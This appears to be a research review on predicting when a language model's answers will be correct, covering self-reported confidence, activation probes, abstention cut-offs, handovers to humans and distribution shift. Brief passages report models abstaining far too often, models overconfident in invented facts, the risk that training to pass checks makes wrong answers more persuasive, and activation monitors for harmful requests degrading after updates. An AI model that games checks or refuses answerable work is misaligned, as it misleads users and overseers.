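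On those problems the average was 0.072, and the effect remained among equally accurate models. But it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median was 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant relationship. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when they were supposed to be judging whether they could. They detected this with a rule that looked for signs in the replies such as equations, numbered steps and phrases like "which gives". Asking a reasoning model for its confidence may therefore use the compute of a full attempt at the question before the model is asked to answer it.

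### How much do the models agree about difficulty?

On factual questions, the 20 models replied much as if they all ranked the questions on the same scale of difficulty and each said no to questions above its own threshold. One common factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their replies on SQuAD, after an adjustment for some models saying yes more often than others. A second factor accounted for 29%, though Moran and Whiting think models that nearly always give the same reply inflated this figure. A common factor also accounted for about 68% of the variation in the models' results.

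Moran and Whiting scored each question on how confident the models were overall and on how well they did. The two scores had a correlation of 0.591 across all the SQuAD questions, but 0.230 on *contentious* questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right. Leaving out the easiest and hardest questions would lower almost any correlation, so the fall overstates the problem somewhat. Still, the models' overall confidence is a poor guide to how well they do on questions that some models can answer and others can't.

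The study relied on single yes-or-no replies, so it could have missed a small amount of self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting preferred this format because models from different companies use percentage scales differently. But a model with a 95% chance of success and one with a 60% chance may both say yes, and the comparison then treats them as equally confident. Each reply was also taken with randomness switched off, so the study can't show whether the model would have given a different reply on a second try. Some SQuAD questions may also be ambiguous without their passages, so part of the shared difficulty could lie in working out what the question means.

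Moran and Whiting partly addressed the first of these limits by asking one or two models per benchmark each question 20 times. The table compares the AUROC of the share of a model's replies that were yes with that of two alternatives. One is the average of all the models' single replies. The other is a simple classifier, trained on graded answers, that uses features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and hedging words.

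| Questions | Target model | Own replies | All models' replies | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |

Claude 3 Haiku's success on factual questions was much easier to predict from the replies of models in general than from its own. The publisher could therefore ask several cheap models whether they know the answer and average their replies. The classifier's results suggest that a model's reasoning contains information that its final yes or no leaves out, although the classifier had the advantage of training on graded answers.

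### Is self-knowledge needed at all?

If the questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, a predictor only has to recognise hard questions and doesn't need access to the target model's knowledge. This would explain why small open models can predict a frontier model's successes on trivia, and why training one large model to predict another works about as well as training it to predict itself.

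Untrained models show the same pattern when they judge finished answers. Xiao and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions. Llama's own estimates had an AUROC of 0.805, and those of Qwen3-32B, an unrelated model, had 0.833. For Gemma 3 27B's answers, Gemma's own estimates were slightly better than Qwen's, at 0.738 against 0.725. Qwen could use its own knowledge to check the answers, but self-knowledge gave neither Llama nor Gemma much of an advantage.

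The best evidence for private knowledge is that, on factual questions that only one of two models gets right, a model's own activations predict its correctness slightly better than the other model's do. Using the best layer of each model, Ashuach and colleagues measured this advantage on TriviaQA at 0.081 AUROC for Gemma 2 9B but only 0.012 for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. When they reduced questions to their names and nouns, these alone accounted for much of the predictive power on factual questions. A probe therefore seems to rely mostly on how familiar the subject is, which other models can judge too.

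These findings are compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because a model's activations can contain some private information about what it knows that its self-reports leave out. A probe learns from graded answers which activation patterns accompany correct answers, but ordinary training does little to make the text of a self-report reflect those patterns. On TriviaQA, for example, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B did far better than the model's own stated percentages.

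Models can report some things about themselves accurately. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests on sensitive topics, in three wordings each, and then made the same requests in new conversations. The predictions were right 80.0% to 95.7% of the time, though accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Refusal depends on the request and the model's training, but whether an answer is factual also depends on the world. A model that has learned the wrong architect for Halifax Town Hall may have no internal sign of the mistake. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one.

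Shared difficulty is enough for the publisher to flag a question about a 1948 water polo captain, because most models would probably get it wrong. It helps much less with a question that the publisher's chatbot gets wrong but similar models get right. To predict that error, the chatbot would need private knowledge of what it knows, and self-reports from models not trained to give them have shown almost none.

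### Training a model to report its chances

Developers can train a model to give better self-reports. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the leading approach is now reinforcement learning that explicitly rewards accurate confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model answers and then states a probability *p*. It earns 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is correct and −*p*² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being correct is *q*, the average reward is

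*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. After this training, the model was more often uncertain when it was wrong. Its activations suggested that the training had mainly improved how well it expressed an existing internal signal, which supports the idea that self-reports normally omit some of that signal.

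Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to state their confidence before giving an answer. During training, the model responds to each question several times, and the share of correct responses becomes the target for its stated confidence. If six of eight are correct, the target is 0.75, and a response that stated 0.95 is penalized by (0.95 − 0.75)², or 0.04. A separate reward for correctness applies only to the answer, so the model can't make its confidence look more accurate by answering evasively.

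Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way using only mathematics. On factual questions, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Stating the estimate takes about ten tokens. For comparison, they also trained a probe and a separate small model to predict success, but the improvements on mathematics did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions. Training the target model itself may therefore generalise better, though the separate model was smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters.

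Better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of this method, without the separate rewards, on a 30-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, the average gap was only 0.023 but the AUROC was 0.508, so the model had learned to state roughly its average success rate every time. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.495. Their own method trains the model to give one estimate before the answer and another after it. They had to start training with the earlier estimate alone, because otherwise it collapsed to a handful of values. For the same model on TriviaQA, the later estimate had an AUROC of 0.857, but they did not report an equivalent score for the earlier one.

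Models trained to state their confidence can also remain badly overconfident on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics to state its confidence after answering was overconfident by 52.4 percentage points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions. Adding a round of confidence training before the reinforcement learning substantially reduced this overconfidence.

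None of these results shows that training gives a model private knowledge about itself. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the estimate made before the answer may reflect cues such as a question's subject, format and difficulty, which another model could learn to use just as well. The publisher can't retrain a closed chatbot, but if the supplier does, the publisher can test whether the new version predicts its own results on a set of graded questions better than an unrelated model predicts them.

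## How does a prediction become a decision to answer, check or hand over?

Whether the chatbot should answer the Halifax question depends on the question's score of 0.62, how much a wrong answer would cost the publisher, and how much a web search costs. The publisher's cut-off of 0.85 already reflects a judgement about those two costs, which a short calculation makes explicit.

### Setting the cut-off

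Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and the fallback costs *c*. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is the cheaper choice when

1 − *p* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*

A cut-off of 0.85 is right if a search costs 15% as much as a wrong answer. For example, if printing the wrong architect's name costs a publisher £40 in corrections, a search would have to cost £6, including the time the editor spends waiting. Tomani and colleagues credit Chow with proposing in 1970 that classifiers should make no prediction when they are uncertain.

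A benchmark's scoring can use the same rule. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above *t*, which matches the rule above with *c* = 1 − *t*. The penalty is 3 points when *t* is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. AA-Omniscience seems to take off one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a *t* of 0.5. A model tuned for it would answer many questions that the publisher would rather check by searching.

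A fallback can also give wrong answers, and *c* has to include them. If the delay from a search adds 0.03 to *c* and the chatbot still gets 12% of the searched questions wrong, *c* is 0.15. A human fact-checker who makes no mistakes but has a *c* of 0.30 is then a worse fallback than search for most questions. But if the chatbot gets half of the searched questions about village history wrong, *c* for a search there is 0.53, so the fact-checker becomes the better fallback and the cut-off for those questions falls to 0.70.

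The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, as *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) points out. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a wrongly routed ticket cost five times as much as a handover, so the break-even cut-off was 0.8. Because of poor confidence scores, the rule handed over every ticket in seven set-ups with prompted language models, which prevented errors but left the models doing none of the work. An operator can instead try many cut-offs on graded prompts and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This requires scores that rank prompts well, but not accurate probabilities, and it reduced costs for all four trained classifiers in the same study.

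Telling a model the cut-off and letting it decide whether to answer is less dependable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model instructed this way abstained far too often. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any cut-off below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a cut-off of about 46%. A separate program that compares the score with the cut-off avoids this problem.

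### What a cut-off does to a thousand prompts

Suppose a chatbot would answer 800 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and a predictor with some cut-off lets 600 through.

| | Chatbot would be right | Chatbot would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Sent to the fallback | 230 | 170 | 400 |

The system answers 600 of the 1,000 prompts, a coverage of 60%, and gets 30 of them wrong. The accepted error rate is therefore 5%, compared with 20% without the predictor. The system stops 170 of the 200 errors, but it also withholds 230 answers that would have been right. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the 30 wrong answers *illusions* and the 230 withheld right answers *omissions*.

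Whether this is a good trade depends on *c*. The next table shows the total loss under three policies, counting one wrong answer as a loss of 1.

| Cost of the fallback, *c* | Answer everything | Use the predictor | Send everything to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 38 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 230 | 500 |

At the publisher's *c* of 0.15, the predictor cuts the cost by more than half compared with answering everything. When searches are almost free, the publisher should search every time. When the fallback costs half as much as an error, using it 400 times costs as much as 200 errors but prevents only 170. With this cut-off, the predictor is worth using only when *c* is between 0.05, the error rate among the answered prompts, and 0.425, the error rate among the withheld ones.

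### How much a system can answer at a given error rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm of an error may still have a limit on the error rate, such as one wrong answer in twenty. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the answered prompts against the share of prompts rejected, so it shows how many prompts must be rejected to meet that limit. In the example, accuracy is 80% with nothing rejected and reaches the required 95% when 40% of prompts are rejected. With a useless predictor the curve would stay flat at 80%, while with a perfect one, which rejects only errors, it would reach 100% when 20% of prompts are rejected.

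Tomani and colleagues drew such curves for a Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, scoring finished answers by semantic entropy. Rejecting the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and rejecting 25% raised it to 92.6%. Per 1,000 questions, the 25% cut-off would withhold about 100 wrong answers and about 150 right ones.

In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues use these curves to find the *predictably valid region*, the largest share of prompts that a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a chosen limit. They prefer this measure to a total cost because costs differ between applications, which makes them awkward for a shared benchmark.

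The limit on the error rate differs from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85 and calibrated scores, every answered prompt has at most a 15% risk of error and most have less, so the error rate among answered prompts will be well below 15%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for error rates, recommends a target equal to the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, which is 15% for the publisher. As a limit on the average error rate, this is too loose, because it allows the model to answer some prompts whose own risk is above 15% and for which a search would be cheaper.

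Coverage falls quickly as the limit tightens, especially with a weak predictor. The table below shows this for a chatbot with 80% accuracy, again assuming that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| Predictor's AUROC | Coverage at 10% errors | Coverage at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.643 (small-model probe on MMLU) | 19% | Under 1% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.834 (small-model probe on TriviaQA) | 76% | 49% |
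| 0.87 (the thousand-prompt example) | 81% | 60% |

PredictaBoard's results fit this pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with predictors that used only the text of the prompt. They combined four kinds of text features with three classifiers to make 12 predictors for each model, or 492 pairs in total. They trained and tested the predictors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most predictors were close to chance, and a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

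The best pairs had good coverage when the required accuracy was 80%, but this was an easy target because the strongest model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. Coverage fell sharply at 90%, and above 95% it was near zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, so an operator should compare them at the error rate it intends to accept. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly reasoning tasks that the predictors had not trained on, coverage was lower still and different pairs performed best.

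These models are old, and GPT-4o is the strongest of them. Newer models start from a higher accuracy, which makes a given limit easier to meet. But limits tend to tighten as models improve. For example, a publisher whose chatbot is right 95% of the time would want a predictor to raise that to 99%.

### Choosing a weaker model that fails predictably

Pacchiardi and colleagues use two self-driving systems to illustrate their preference for a weaker but more predictable model. System A always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. System B does better overall, but its failures follow no pattern. A driver can take over from system A after dark, but cannot tell when to take over from system B.

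Under the threshold rule, a less accurate chatbot can be the better choice if its errors are predictable. Suppose chatbot A is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, and a perfect predictor identifies which are which. Chatbot B has a 90% chance of being right on every question. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and using the fallback as a loss of 0.15, chatbot B should answer everything, for an average loss of 0.10 per question. Chatbot A sends a fifth of its questions to the fallback, for an average loss of 0.03. Its average loss stays lower until the fallback's loss is half that of a wrong answer.

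Most of that advantage comes from the perfect predictor. With the predictor from the thousand-prompt example, an 80% accurate chatbot costs 0.09 per question, only slightly less than chatbot B. Because PredictaBoard's predictors were weak, an operator would usually do better to pick the more accurate model, unless its own tests showed that the less accurate model's failures were easy to predict.

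### Predicting before or checking after

A system can also apply the threshold rule to a finished answer, but the probability is then a different quantity, as Finlay and colleagues explain. Before the answer, it is P(correct | prompt), an average over all the replies the model might give. Afterwards, it is P(correct | prompt, reasoning, answer), the probability that one particular reply is correct. If the chatbot names the right architect of Halifax Town Hall six times in ten, the best possible prediction before it answers is always 0.6. A check on the finished answer can give the correct name, Charles Barry, a high score and a wrong one, such as George Gilbert Scott, a low score.

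Several 2026 papers measured how much the extra information helps. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of success before attempting each question and again after seeing their own answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) trained probes on five open models' activations at the same two points. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on the activations of Qwen3-8B. The table gives AUROCs on factual questions.

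| Estimate | Target model | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report (Kale) | GPT-5.4 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| Self-report (Kale) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Probe (Kale) | Average of five open models | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Small network (Ni and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.725 |

Checking afterwards did better every time. The self-report figures are uncertain by about ±0.05, so neither of those gains is conclusive on its own. Ni and colleagues also caution that their two networks differed in more than timing. They trained both on mathematics, which probably lowered both scores on factual questions.

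A small gain in AUROC can let a chatbot answer many more prompts within the same error limit. For a chatbot with 80% accuracy across all prompts, if no more than 10% of the answers it gives can be wrong, the bell-curve calculation gives a coverage of about 41% of prompts at an AUROC of 0.696 and 60% at 0.756.

The difference can be much larger on mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reports had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, before it tried the problems and 0.791 afterwards.

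Checking an answer takes fewer extra resources if the system would have generated the answer anyway. Ni and colleagues timed both estimates on competition mathematics. Predicting before answering took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while checking required the solution first, which took 58 to 230 seconds to generate. Answers to factual questions are much shorter than these solutions. Across the domains in the distillation study, an estimate made after answering took 2.2 to 2.5 times the resources of one made before.

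Predicting first saves little when most prompts get an answer. In the thousand-prompt example, it saves generating 400 answers. If the cut-off withheld only 50 prompts, it would save generating 50. The model would generate the other 950 answers either way, so checking them would add only the work of the check itself.

*Future Confidence Distillation* describes a way to get part of the benefit without generating an answer. It has three steps:

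1. Train a probe on activations from after the answer to estimate whether the answer is right.
2. Record that probe's probability for each training question.
3. Train a second probe to predict those probabilities from the activations before the answer.

In use, only the second probe runs. On factual questions its AUROC was 0.731, more than half the way from 0.696 to 0.756, probably because a probability of 0.7 gives the second probe more information about a question than a single 1 or 0, which partly reflects luck. A few hundred graded questions were enough, but the probes transferred poorly between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

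Checking an answer, unlike predicting beforehand whether it will be correct, leaves the system open to persuasive wrong answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this with training on human feedback, which can make a model's answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Training a model to pass an automatic check could have the same effect.

Models can also be overconfident in answers they have already produced. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its success on logic puzzles less accurately after answering them than before. Its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate grew from 0.341 to 0.472. Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers from both models by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest confidence, averaging 0.837 before the models answered and still 0.758 afterwards.

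This limits what an operator can gain by using both methods. Suppose the publisher checks the 600 answers that passed the predictor, and the check stops half of the 30 wrong ones along with 60 right ones. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 5% to 2.9% (15 of 525). But the predictor passed those 30 errors because it rated them as safe, and if the check rates them the same way, it will stop far fewer than half.

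### Using both in one system

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts first and checks afterwards. It is for organisations such as clinics that run a small model on their own hardware and can't send hard questions to a frontier model. The small model can answer directly or reason at length first, which is slower but usually more accurate. If neither works, the system hands the question to a person.

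Alkiek and colleagues judge the system by the average of three costs:

*R* = E[*e*] + *λ*E[*T*] + *μ*E[*d*]

Here *e* is 1 if the system delivers a wrong answer, *T* is the time taken in seconds and *d* is 1 if it hands over the question. The constants *λ* and *μ* set how much each second and each handover count relative to a wrong answer, so *μ* corresponds to *c*. In the main tests on a single device, ten seconds counted as much as one percentage point of accuracy, which makes *λ* 0.001.

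They fine-tune the model so that its activations better reflect whether it will succeed, then fit two kinds of probe. One uses the activations at the end of the prompt and the other uses those at the end of the answer. The system tries its ways of answering in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. If the first probe's estimate for this way of answering is below a *skip threshold*, move on to the next way without generating anything.
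2. Otherwise, generate the answer. If the second probe's estimate is at or above a *fall-through threshold*, stop with this answer. If not, discard it and move on.
3. If no answer has passed by the last way, generate that one and stop.
4. Deliver the answer if its estimate is at or above a *deferral threshold*. Otherwise, hand the question to a person.

The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 4B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with handovers switched off.

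| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 s |

HARISSA lost half a point of accuracy but took well under half the time, because it reasoned on only 29% of the questions. The prediction made before the answer contributed nothing to this result. When Alkiek and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of questions, the best skip threshold was 0, so the system always generated the direct answer and then checked it. The check performed much better than the prediction (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.63), and a direct answer took an eighth as long as reasoning. A version that relied on the prediction alone reached 85.2% accuracy but took 55.1 seconds.

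Prediction did help on a server with four sizes of the model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The smallest gets more than half of the MedQA questions wrong, so running it often wastes time. HARISSA skipped the smallest model for most questions and reached 81.8% accuracy in 11.6 seconds. FrugalGPT and Self-REF, two earlier systems that always start with the smallest model, reached about 70% in nearly the same time. When HARISSA couldn't skip models, it reached 75.5% in 13.3 seconds.

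However, much of that advantage didn't require predictions for individual prompts. Using the 4-billion-parameter model for every question gives 78.8% accuracy in 9.8 seconds, which beats both earlier systems. A task-level estimate would have been enough to show that the smallest model is a poor choice for MedQA. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, always using the 4-billion-parameter model was 2.9 points more accurate than HARISSA and took 0.7 seconds longer.

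### Handing over to a person

Alkiek and colleagues tested handovers separately. Both columns of wrong answers below are percentages of all questions, and BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Setting and questions | Handed over | Wrong answers, no handovers | Wrong answers, with handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| Device, MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| Device, BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% |
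| Server, MedQA | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Server, MedMCQA | 0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Server, BBH | 2.8% | 8.7% | 6.0% |

On the device, handing over 8.7% of the MedQA questions to a person removed about a third of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as handing over the same number at random. The system would have answered slightly under half of those questions correctly. Of the answers it still gave, 10.6% were wrong.

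The check also compared well with other ways of choosing which answers to withhold, such as using the probability the model assigned to its own wording. When each method handed over 10% of the questions, HARISSA's check left the fewest wrong answers in five of the six cases.

On the server, the system handed over no medical questions, although 18% of its MedQA answers and 40% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. This is probably because Alkiek and colleagues set the deferral threshold equal to the fall-through threshold, which they had chosen from values between 0.3 and 0.7 with handovers switched off. Under the threshold rule, even a deferral threshold of 0.7 would be right only if a person's time cost 30% as much as a wrong answer. A clinic where a doctor's review costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer would need a deferral threshold of 0.9, whichever fall-through threshold is fastest.

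## When do the predictions stop holding?

A cut-off chosen on graded prompts keeps errors within a limit only while the system and its prompts stay much the same. Researchers call a difference between the prompts a predictor was trained on and those it receives in use *distribution shift*. In earlier tests, small-model probes transferred poorly between datasets, probes trained on trivia failed on school mathematics, and coverage in PredictaBoard was even lower on unfamiliar tasks. A predictor can also fail on familiar prompts if the chatbot starts to reason for longer, gains a search tool or gets an update.

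### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons at length can correct an early mistake or make a new one many steps later, so the prompt does less to determine whether its final answer is correct.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's answer to each problem was the most common of five attempts. The last column shows results for a classifier that uses only the words in the problem.

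| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The model solved more problems with more effort, but the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones the model would fail. A non-linear probe (a small neural network) recovered much of the loss at high effort but none at medium. The word-frequency classifier also lost 0.10, which suggests that the prompts had become less informative.

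These AUROCs are rough because each is an average over three datasets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of those, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe scored the two failures. The trend has firmer support from a test on almost 3,000 school competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. On programming problems, however, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

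The competition problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Across several models, probes predicted these human ratings much better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted each model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them. Yet the probe was better than the human ratings at predicting the model's failures. A publisher that asked its editors to flag hard questions would therefore miss some questions that are hard for its chatbot.

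An operator can reduce prediction errors by training the predictor on answers produced at the effort setting used in deployment, and by checking finished answers when the model reasons at length.

Probes also need to be compared with simple predictors such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve 444 programming tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so it was detecting more than length.

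However, length is an easy baseline to beat. For tasks from the same benchmark, the word-frequency classifier in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, compared with up to 0.91 for a linear probe, though with different target models. A predictor can score very well by relying on the vocabulary of its training set, but that score can drop when the vocabulary changes.

Both studies concern mathematics and code. Recalling an architect's name takes fewer steps than solving a problem in either field, so longer reasoning may harm predictions less for factual questions, but neither study tested this.

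### A new language or new wording

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes on one programming language and tested them on others, using Python, C++ and Java. One probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, its AUROC averaged 0.891 in the language it was trained on and 0.755 in the others. The model's own confidence in a finished program, which needs no training, stayed at about 0.76, so the probe did no better than this signal in a new language. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.669.

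Campos and colleagues also tried to make probes more robust by restricting them to six directions in the activations, chosen because they control the model's verdict on a finished program. When the probes predicted whether that verdict was right in a new programming language, the restriction raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder but didn't help for gpt-oss-20b.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on factual questions in French and applied it unchanged to five other languages. For Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC before the answer was 0.73 in French, between 0.67 and 0.72 in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and 0.57 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese questions reached about 0.78, so the activations contained information that the French probe mostly missed.

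Calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages than on how closely related the languages were. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 8B got 27% right in French and 40% in English, and the average gap between the probe's scores and the success rate grew from 0.16 in French to 0.26 in English. A predictor can therefore rank questions tolerably well in a new language but still need a new cut-off. Graded questions in the new language help with both ranking and calibration.

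Smaller changes can also affect the predictions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept factual questions fixed and reworded only the instructions around them. In one case, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on how they asked for it. Methods with good AUROC or calibration were not always robust to rewording. The method with the best AUROC, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True", was also sensitive to wording. Separately trained classifiers were less sensitive.

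All of these methods scored finished answers. A predictor that uses the target model's activations from before it answers has a similar weakness, because new instructions change those activations. The publisher should therefore keep its instructions fixed, and retest the predictor if it does change them.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. If an editor follows the Halifax question with "And when did it open?", a predictor trained on complete, single questions has to score a prompt unlike any in its training set.

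### Web search and other tools

The Halifax question's score of 0.62 applies only when the chatbot answers from memory. When it searches the web, success depends on whether the answer is online, whether the search finds the right page and whether the chatbot uses that page.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. Of the questions it answered, GPT-5.6 Luna got 23.3% right from memory and 93.5% right with search. A predictor trained on answers from memory would correctly give these questions low scores, but those scores might not help much in finding the few searched answers that were wrong.

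High scores can also be wrong when a fact changes after the predictor is trained. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked a search-enabled model whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. A predictor trained before March would probably have rated this a safe question about a well-known company.

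Across seven model set-ups, answers based only on the short extracts in search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. The publisher's system passes pages to the chatbot along with the question, so it should avoid many of these errors if it finds the right pages.

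Models often have trouble finding current answers, even with search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) found that search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% on questions about fixed facts. On questions whose answers had changed since its training, GPT-5 reached only 71.4% with search, and the four models tested failed mainly because they wrote poor search queries and chose poor sources. Search also made the models' confidence less well calibrated.

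*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a model with 3 billion parameters. After the model was trained to use search, its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. But on questions it got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.948. Running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to the clear feedback a program gives. Training that rewarded accurate confidence cut the calibration error of search models by up to 68%. In both this study and Kale's, models stated their confidence along with an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about predictors that run before the model answers.

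Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compares answers with and without retrieved text. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, one measure of answer quality averaged 0.680 without retrieval, 0.636 with it, and 0.779 for the better of the two answers to each question. The publisher could get some of the gain from using the better answer by training one predictor on answers from memory and another on answers from search, then searching only when the predicted score with search is enough higher to justify it.

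### Updates to the model

Old labels can become wrong even when an update improves the chatbot. Suppose the old version answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a perfect predictor flagged the other 200. The new version corrects 120 of those errors but gets 40 of the other 800 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but the predictor's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.77. The predictor misses all 40 new errors and withholds 120 answers that would now be right.

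An update can also rearrange the activations that a probe uses. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models to detect things like harmful requests and private information, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular purpose, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3% of cases.

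The information had usually moved within the activations instead of disappearing. In targeted tests, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning.

Some probes still work after much larger changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes that detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models derived from those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the original set of prompts fell by at most 0.011.

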